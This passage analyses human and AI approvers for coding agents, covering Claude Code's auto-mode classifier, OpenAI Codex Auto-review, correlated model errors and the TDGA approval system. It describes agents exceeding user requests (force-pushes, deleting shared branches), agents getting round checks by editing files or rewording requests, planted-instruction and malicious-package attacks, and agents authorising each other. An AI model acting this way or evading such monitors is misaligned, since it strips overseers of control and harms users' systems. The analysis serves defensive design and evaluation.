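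Someone other than Dana therefore has to write the shop's limits, and those limits have to hold no matter what she asks for. Progent supports this with fixed rules that a company writes in advance. A policy generated for a task can add restrictions, but it can't permit anything the fixed rules forbid. Progent's rules apply to each call separately, so the refund tool would still have to keep the running total.

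## Claude Code: human approvers compared with a classifier

Sapien fixes its rules before the agent starts and never asks the user about a blocked call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by contrast, originally had the user decide on each command. Since March 2026, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, has been able to make most of those decisions instead. Anthropic later tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands, and the people did far worse.

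### A prompt before each command

Claude Code works on a developer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records that Claude Code had read-only access by default and needed the user's explicit approval to edit a file or run a command.

The agent proposed actions and the developer approved them. This separated the agent's duties from the developer's, but nobody else had to approve what the developer asked for. Someone who asks Claude Code for a change and then approves every step towards it has the same control as Priya has on a GitHub repository that requires no second approval.

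A long task could produce dozens or hundreds of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

Users' settings are better evidence that they were tired of the prompts, and they show that many users were already running commands without human approval before the classifier arrived. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips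 nearly all prompts.

### Written rules first, then the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the new arrangement on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers. The arrangement became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another default.

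Anthropic's documentation lists many exceptions, but in general an action in auto mode goes through four steps:

1. Written rules apply first. A deny rule refuses the action, an ask rule sends it to the developer, and an allow rule lets it run.
2. Routine actions pass. Claude may read files and edit those in the folder where it is working. Edits to a few sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings, do not count as routine.
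3. The classifier decides on everything else, mainly commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

The first two steps are a standard policy engine. Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt cannot change what the written rules permit, because ordinary software enforces them. Auto mode also suspends the very broad allow rules that many users had written, since these would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force.

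The classifier also has written rules, but they are in plain English, and it has to judge whether an action fits them. Anthropic divides the prohibitions into hard and soft rules. A hard rule, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, applies whatever the user says. A soft rule doesn't apply if a written exception covers the action or the user asks for exactly that action.

Suppose Priya, the manufacturer's developer, tells Claude to "clean up old branches", a request Anthropic adapted from its own incident log. Claude first lists the branches, which is allowed because it changes nothing. It then asks to run a command that would delete every matching branch on the shared server. The classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and Priya may have meant only the copies on her own computer. If she then tells Claude to delete a specific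 branch from the server, and names it, the classifier can allow that deletion.

Some of the default rules protect segregation of duties by stopping Claude from approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, or changing its own permissions. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to the main branch among the actions the classifier blocks, but the current defaults allow it unless the branch's name marks it as a release branch. A company that wants a colleague to review every change therefore has to enforce this with GitHub's branch rules.

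The fourth step means that an action the classifier has refused may go to the developer for approval, even though developers were the less reliable approvers in Anthropic's own test. But a prompt that appears only after several refusals is rare and comes with an obvious warning, so the developer may read it more carefully than one of many routine prompts.

### What Anthropic withholds from the classifier

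The classifier receives the developer's messages, the actions Claude has requested, and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It does not receive Claude's explanations or the results of Claude's actions, such as the contents of a web page.

Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that Claude cannot mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It leaves out the results because they could contain an attacker's instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and Claude tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file's contents, but it does receive the command, and can block it because the user never asked to send passwords to a stranger.

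AWS, by contrast, advises companies to show human reviewers the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested different inputs for its classifier and found that the classifier did worse on a set of unauthorised actions when it also received Claude's messages and the results. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest unauthorised ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

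Withholding the results from the classifier hides where Claude got the details of an action. If Priya says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the job ID or invented it. CaMeL's labels record where such values came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

CLAUDE.md is a possible weak point because both the agent and the classifier read it. Anthropic stops a project's settings files from changing the classifier's rules, since anyone who can edit the project could otherwise add exceptions. An attacker who can edit CLAUDE.md might still influence both models with the same sentence, although the hard rules would still apply.

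The agent and the classifier may also share blind spots, because the classifier usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and a developer can choose the same model for the agent. The classifier works from different evidence than the agent does, which partly offsets this risk.

To save time, the classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons about them. In March the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of unauthorised ones. Adding the slower check cut the share wrongly blocked to 0.4% but raised the share missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the classifier would interrupt legitimate work less often.

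### One dangerous command per tester

For the August comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 people, whom Anthropic describes as "paid professional testers" in its article and as developers in one of the article's charts. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their approvals.

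Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Each tester saw one such prompt, so 1,053 is the number of both testers and dangerous prompts, but not of all prompts in the study.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two approvers stopped a command, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

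| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Going by the table, if every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, 110 would have got through, instead of 116 with the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference, but a second approver who clicks through prompts as these testers did adds almost nothing.

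Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. These figures quantify the decline that Brandwine described at Amazon. Part of the decline could arise because testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts.

Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so approval fatigue explains less of the result than one might expect. Showing developers fewer prompts would probably help, but if this group is typical, it would not make them good at judging individual commands.

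### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result when it made that product the default. It reports only one kind of error from the study. An approver that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, so the 89% means little without a false denial rate for the same version of the classifier. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands the researchers used. If hundreds of testers saw the same command, the classifier's score is based on far fewer separate decisions than 1,053.

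The study probably understates how well owners protect their own systems. The testers were paid to work in an environment that nobody needed, so they had little reason to care, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do no harm there. A developer who might lose a week's work or a customer database would probably read more carefully. But to match the classifier, owners would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

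Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

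This makes it less likely that the testers' indifference explains everything, but the evidence is weak because users chose their own mode. Users who approved commands manually may have been working on riskier systems, where more harm would occur however closely they paid attention. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known examples.

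Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and left it almost nothing to stop. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more confirmation from outside Anthropic. He also describes an attack that he doubts any classifier could stop. A malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to download "model files" before it runs the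 tests, and the download command is itself a program that steals data. An approver who sees only the command would think it was ordinary preparation.

Willison would rather keep harmful tools and valuable data out of the agent's reach, which a company can do with either kind of approver.

### Why the March and August figures differ

Anthropic's earlier figures look worse for the classifier. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

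| Test | Harmful actions | Missed by the classifier | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, real actions beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| March, synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| August, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | 86.4% |

The fall in the miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August does not show that the classifier improved. The August commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 actions in March were plausible steps towards something the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate in March could have been anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also changed the classifier between the two tests, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the classifier and how much from the cases.

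Comparing March's 17% with the testers' 86.4% would be no better. The testers never saw the 52 actions, and some of those actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, which means that a person was paying attention in at least those cases.

In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It had trouble judging how much a short request authorised. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

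*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions in its test, and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. The benchmark's 128 requests had a clear purpose but deliberately left open the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier.

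The researchers do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer of these ambiguous cases. They tested an early version in April, and a newer one might do better. But agents can still avoid the check by editing files. When an agent could not find the usual command for a job, it sometimes edited a file to the same effect. Anthropic allows such edits because a developer can inspect and undo them later with version control. That is reasonable for source code, but less so for a file whose changes take effect immediately on a live system.

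### Approving a plan instead of a step

Anthropic reports that the same users who approve 97% of single prompts reject 39% of plans. In plan mode, Claude reads the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can also edit it or tell Claude to keep planning.

The difference suggests that people pay more attention when they approve a larger unit of work. To judge a command, Priya has to work out what a line of code will do and whether it matters, whereas to judge a plan she only has to check that it describes what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. A plan also arrives once, before Claude has spent an hour on the work, so she loses little by refusing it.

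But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design or remembering a requirement. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, most of which are routine. Anthropic has not reported a test with dangerous steps planted in plans, so the 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they notice the dangers in them.

A harmless plan can also be followed by a harmful command. Priya might approve a plan to "remove unused branches" without learning which ones Claude considers unused. Sapien would block a call outside its policy, but no step in Claude Code's order of decision blocks a command for being absent from the approved plan. Since approving a plan doesn't check the commands that follow, it seems sensible to have a person review the plan and to have written rules and the classifier check each command.

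Some companies have moved the human decision to the end of the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

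Reviewing the finished code lets a reviewer see the whole change, but it comes too late to stop a command that has already deleted a database. It also adds to reviewers' work, since Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests.

The engineers in Vorwerck's article still keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every call by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health has told the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so they may not be typical, but their division of labour is sensible because it lets them focus on a few actions that are hard to undo.

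Anthropic gives similar advice and still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Nobody has measured whether reviewers catch more problems when these prompts are rare and the system is their own. Since a small change in October, Claude Code has stopped developers from approving a blocked action from the list of recent blocks if they cannot read all of it, even if only because the window is too short. This restriction, which Citigroup's trader did not face, should at least make it harder to approve actions without reading them.

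### A control that reads "a developer approves each action"

Many companies may have a sentence like this in their security policies. On 14 August, the sentence could have become untrue at a company on the Team plan without anyone there changing a setting, because the company had relied on a default that its supplier controlled.

At first, auto mode remained opt-in for organisations on the Enterprise plan and for those using Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But by November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, with Claude Code version 2.1.283 or later.

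Only organisations whose accounts use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, must still opt in to auto mode. Their developers can switch to it by pressing two keys unless an administrator has disabled it. Automated runs, with no person present, also start in manual mode on current versions, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged that approval.

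Restoring the old default is not enough to make the sentence literally true. A company's administrators can disable auto mode and the mode that skips prompts, in settings that developers cannot override. They also have to look for allow rules, which let commands run without approval even in manual mode. Claude can still read most project files without asking after these changes. If the company's developers behave like the testers, the control will stop about one dangerous command in seven.

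It would be better to decide which actions need a person and write the control around those.

| What the company wants | How to enforce it |
|---|---|
| A developer approves each push of code to the shared server | An ask rule for the push command, plus branch rules on GitHub |
| Claude never runs a particular command | A deny rule in the administrators' settings, with a sandbox in case Claude writes the command another way |
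| Someone other than the requester approves each change | A required second approval on GitHub, because Claude Code's prompts go to the person using it |
| A person approves changes to live systems | Credentials that only a separate release process holds, with an approval step before it runs |

The first row needs both parts because an ask rule matches the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a command with an extra option between the two words. A developer can also override the company's own soft rules for the classifier by adding a personal exception. Such an exception does not override deny rules in the administrators' settings.

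An auditor can test whether a company's human approvals work by using the method of Anthropic's study. Unlike the study's testers, the company's developers would be protecting systems they depend on.

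## OpenAI Codex: a second agent as the approver

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also used to rely on its user for approvals. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a setting that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox without approval, so the second agent decides only on requests to act outside the sandbox.

### Why OpenAI offered an alternative to the user

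By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run commands that need no network access. On a developer's computer, the operating system enforces these limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex needs approval for anything else, such as downloading a package or editing a file in another folder.

Many of these approval requests are mundane, and users found ways to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that some users switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, and others approve commands they don't fully understand. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed the command that starts Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, so a restricted agent could have launched an unrestricted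 copy of itself.

Auto-review changes only who answers approval requests and leaves the sandbox unchanged. Users answer them by default and have to turn auto-review on.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Priya, the manufacturer's developer, asks Codex to find out why the nightly invoice import fails. Codex finds an error log containing customers' details and tries to upload it to a public website that analyses logs.

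1. The sandbox blocks the upload because network access is off. Codex asks to run the command outside the sandbox.
2. The reviewer receives the exact command and a shortened record of the session. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page, explains that this record typically includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also inspect files without changing them, though it rarely does.
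3. The reviewer rates the risk of the action from low to critical, and the user's authorisation from unknown to high. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists these ratings among the fields that Codex records, along with a written reason.
4. The reviewer weighs the two ratings. A low- or medium-risk action can go ahead if the policy allows it. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and a critical one is always refused. Uploading customers' details to an unknown website is at least high-risk, and Priya asked only for a diagnosis, so the reviewer refuses.
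5. Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It can take a materially safer route, such as searching the log on Priya's computer, or stop and ask her.

If Priya had told Codex to upload that log to that website, the reviewer might have approved the upload. The reviewer is therefore better at protecting Priya from mistakes by Codex than at protecting the manufacturer from mistakes by Priya.

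The other possible outcomes are less obvious:

| Outcome of the review | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Approval | The command runs |
| Denial | Codex looks for a safer route or asks the user |
| Timeout | The command does not run, but Codex learns that a timeout alone does not prove it unsafe |
| The reviewer fails or gives an unreadable answer | The command does not run |
| Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews | Codex stops working on the user's current message |

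The limits on repeated denials make it harder for an agent to keep rewording a request until the reviewer misses the danger. The second limit matters because an agent could avoid the first by mixing in harmless requests, since any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Even with both limits, an agent could have nine of every 50 attempts refused without reaching either.

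Priya can overrule a denial by typing "/approve" and choosing one action from a list of up to ten recent denials. Her approval allows one retry of exactly that action. The retry also goes to the reviewer, a second check that Citigroup's trader did not face. The reviewer takes her approval into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

### Where the 200 and the 99% come from

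Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex acted inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved | 713 |
| The reviewer refused and Codex found a safer route | 4 |
| The reviewer refused and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, 720 of these actions would have interrupted someone, compared with three under Auto-review. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's general claim of roughly 200-fold, though the ratio depends on the task and the sandbox settings.

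In the same example, Codex recovered from four of seven denials. OpenAI reports that across its internal deployment, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. OpenAI does not explain how it judged which solutions were acceptable. The reviewer sees Codex's alternative only if it crosses the sandbox boundary, so some of these solutions ran without review.

The 99.1% approval rate comes from a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions in March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues describe measuring the reviewer against requests that users had approved, so the figure is mainly a check on false denials. The reviewer denied less than 1% of those requests, and in some of those cases the user may have been wrong to approve.

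A 99% approval rate would not show that the reviewer was lax, even if the sample had covered every request. Suppose Codex makes 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A good reviewer refuses 45 of the harmful requests and mistakenly refuses 45 harmless ones, so it approves 99.1% of all requests and stops 90% of the harmful ones. A reviewer that refuses 90 requests at random has the same approval rate but will probably stop at most one harmful request. To tell these reviewers apart, OpenAI has to test them on requests it knows are harmful.

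### Tests with invented dangers

Real sessions at OpenAI contain few dangerous requests, so Trębacz and colleagues used existing and synthetic test cases:

| Harmful cases | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Codex goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions tell Codex to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
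| The same, plus planted instructions to delete or tamper with data | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), where one refusal anywhere in a session counts as a catch | 96.1% |

The headline figure for planted instructions is 99.3%, and the 90.2% appears only in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If they are right, those cases should not have counted as harmful. A company that worries about losing data should probably plan around the lower figure.

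The MonitoringBench score is also generous because it counts refusals late in a session, which may come after the damage. OpenAI does not report how many cases any of the tests contained. It also did not give the same cases to people, so the results, unlike Anthropic's comparison for its classifier, do not show whether the reviewer beats a human approver.

OpenAI reports that its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it does not offer Auto-review as a guarantee of security. It also does not expect Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

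The reviewer sees fewer of Codex's actions when the sandbox is larger. The sample settings in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) let Codex write anywhere in a folder called "development". This avoids many approval requests, but the reviewer would not see Codex delete the wrong project in that folder. The sample settings also require staff to use the sandbox, which rules out Full Access, and block websites such as the text-sharing site Pastebin regardless of the reviewer's decision.

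### How separate the reviewer is from Codex

Trębacz and colleagues argue that separate roles matter because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge whether one action should run and has no incentive to complete the task.

In the first version, which OpenAI describes in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer could not write files or request approvals. These limits enforced static separation of duties because the reviewer could never become a proposer.

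OpenAI also tried to stop Codex from persuading the reviewer. The reviewer's early instructions, in *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, were to treat the session record and planned action as untrusted evidence. Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, changed the software so that it would not pass on Codex's justification as the reason for retrying a blocked command.

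But the reviewer receives Codex's updates to the user and the results of its tool calls, both of which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. This lets OpenAI's reviewer check where Codex got a file name, but it also lets planted instructions reach both agents.

The two agents may also be the same model. At the end of April, OpenAI's reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly, and the design doesn't require the main agent to use a different model. In the first version, the reviewer used the main agent's model if GPT-5.4 was unavailable. Two weeks before OpenAI identified the reviewer as GPT-5.4, a code change had replaced that name with "codex-auto-review", which Daniel Vaughan, in *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), takes to be a variant built for the job. Special training might make the reviewer's judgement more independent, but the new name isn't evidence that OpenAI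 did any.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the approver might help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking wrong answers at random would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

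After adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A company therefore can't assume that a reviewer from another supplier is independent.

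More accurate models also had more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. For a choice between two answers, such as approve or refuse, it can take this form:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose two reviewers are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases, with both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. If they instead agree in 91% of cases, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, more than five times as many as with independent errors.

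Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

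This complicates OpenAI's finding that more powerful models make better reviewers. A more powerful reviewer should miss fewer dangerous actions overall, but it may miss more of the ones that a powerful coding agent proposes by mistake. Synthetic cases may not reveal this, because researchers choose the dangers in them instead of collecting the agent's own errors. The best test would use harmful actions that Codex has proposed, though these are rare.

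Both papers studied exam-style questions and models that are now old. They are good evidence that two models are unlikely to be fully independent, but they can't provide a miss rate for Auto-review.

### Reviews of 248,641 pull requests

Evidence from real software projects is more recent but even less direct. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents on public GitHub projects between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

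If AI products went easy on their own code, one might expect fewer comments on it. Three of the four products that reviewed enough of both kinds wrote more:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request from its own product | From other products |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The averages differ mostly because a few pull requests received very many comments. A typical pull request got similar treatment from either kind of reviewer. The two groups also differed in size, programming language and project, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn against concluding that the pairing caused the difference.

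Daniel Vaughan's *AI Reviews AI* applies the study to Auto-review and concludes that a reviewer from the same family produces fewer comments than an outside one. The study's figures suggest the opposite, though they show no real difference for Codex. They also cover reviews of finished code, which is a different task from approving a single command.

The larger problem is that comments don't show whether a reviewer caught the defects, since a reviewer can write eight comments about style and overlook a security hole. The researchers did not know which pull requests contained defects or which models the products were running. Two products may use the same model, and one product may use several, so the study can't test for shared blind spots.

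Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment to test whether using a different model as the reviewer helps. Researchers would plant known faults in realistic pull requests, then compare how many the same model, a related model and an unrelated model catch. Until someone runs it, using a different model family for the reviewer is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unknown. Giving the reviewer different evidence seems at least as promising, since the Revlon approvers all missed the error because they relied on the same screen.

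### Agents approving one another

Anthropic uses Claude for much of its code writing and review. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Several agents look for bugs in each pull request, others vote on the findings, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then rates the risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one, and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can still refer a change to a person.

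Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the aim as using as little human review time as possible without increasing reverts or incidents. @IT reports that the share of pull requests needing a revert fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026, while the number merged more than doubled. This is encouraging, but the revert figure is Anthropic's own, and better code or tests could also have reduced reverts.

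The arrangement reserves human approval for riskier changes, but it makes the classifier an approver too. If the classifier wrongly rates a change as low-risk and the reviewing agents miss the fault, the change can go ahead without human approval. Errors that the reviewing agents share would matter most in such cases.

With several agents, the roles can also become circular. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by a vendor of risk-management software, warns that agents with modest permissions can together carry out an action that none of them was authorised to take. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, points out that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

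Suppose the manufacturer has a purchasing agent and a finance agent. The purchasing agent marks a new supplier's invoice as valid because the supplier is on the finance agent's approved list. The finance agent added the supplier to the list because the purchasing agent had accepted an invoice from it. The log shows two parties at every step, but neither agent checked whether the supplier exists.

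Mutual review does not always create such a circle. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted 18,114 cases in which Copilot reviewed Codex's pull requests and 4,772 in which Codex reviewed Copilot's. These were different pull requests, and each reviewer could read the code directly. The danger arises when an agent accepts another's approval in place of evidence, or when two agents learn to trade approvals.

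Auto-review's reviewer makes no requests for Codex to approve, so the two cannot simply approve each other's requests. But the reviewer relies on the user's messages to judge whether an action is authorised. If another agent writes those messages, the reviewer may treat that agent's wishes as a person's consent. Two agents could then authorise each other's high-risk actions by acting as each other's user. A company that lets agents give each other work should therefore have its software label which messages come from people, and accept only those as authorisation for high-risk actions.

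## An experiment with four separate roles and 313 test actions

Labels that show which messages come from people help only if agents cannot edit them. TDGA, a system one researcher presented in a September 2026 preprint, extends this idea to everything between an agent and the computer it works on. Ordinary software approves or rejects each action, runs those it approves and keeps the records, and the agent cannot change the rules or the records. The researcher tested 313 actions on the full system and on weaker versions of it. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much protection each layer adds.

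### Four roles and three verdicts

TDGA divides the work among four parties:

- The planner proposes an action.
- The policy gate compares the proposal with written rules and returns a verdict.
- The executor, which alone holds the necessary privileges, runs the action.
- The auditor reviews the records and has no say in whether an action runs.

A proposal can reach the gate as the text of a command or as a form with named fields, such as the action "delete" and the folder to delete. The form is easier to check because the gate doesn't have to work out what a command would do.

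The gate's three verdicts are "allow", "ask" and "deny". If the manufacturer's agent were tidying a server, the gate might allow it to list the files in a folder, ask a person before it deletes old invoice drafts, and deny a request to delete the supplier database. "Deny" stands unless someone explicitly overrides it. "Ask" needs a person's approval on the spot, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time. The log doesn't attribute that refusal to anyone, because no person made the decision.

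In the main results, however, the researcher counted every "ask" as if the action had run, even though the system treats silence as a refusal. When no person is present, the agent may end up answering its own request, and a manipulated agent would say yes. The results therefore measure what the software stops without a human approver. A company with attentive approvers would be better protected than the results suggest, but one whose approvers resemble Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, would be only slightly better protected.

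Giving an agent four named roles does not by itself separate them. *CURA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen and has a gate, a planner and an executor. The gate was supposed only to look, but it had eight tools for operating the screen, which took effect immediately. In one recorded run, the gate left a temporary file on the desktop and an application open. The agent's verifying phase reported success whenever the executor said it was done, without checking anything.

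### An approval for one exact action

A TDGA approval has two properties. It covers only the exact bytes that will run, and it works once.

The first property relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The approval contains the hash of the file that the approver accepted. Just before running the file, the executor calculates the hash again and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. For the second property, the executor records that it has used the approval and refuses to accept it again.

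Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes a short program that pays the paper supplier $18,400, and the finance clerk approves it. What the agent can do next depends on the kind of approval:

| What the agent does next | Approval names the file and works once | Approval covers the exact bytes but works repeatedly | Approval covers the exact bytes and works once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program as approved | Pays $18,400 | Pays $18,400 | Pays $18,400 |
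| Changes the account number first, then runs it | Pays the wrong account | Refused | Refused |
| Runs the approved program three times | Pays $18,400 | Pays $55,200 | Pays $18,400 |

Even without malicious intent, the agent might rewrite the program to fix a bug it has just noticed, or run it again because the bank was slow to confirm the first payment.

European payment law applies the first property to customers who pay online. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), the code that authenticates a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The regulation's chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* adds that changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. Read literally, this rule would let someone move money between two payees in the same batch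 without invalidating the code.

The manufacturer should not assume that its bank works this way. Regulators may exempt payment processes that are open only to businesses if they judge those processes secure enough.

*L3M* (2026) describes another system for running agents. It combines approval of exact bytes with a further separation, in which no party both writes a program and runs it. In one example, a builder produces a program but cannot run it, and a runner receives the program by its hash but cannot change it. Developers can use this pattern in L3M but are not required to.

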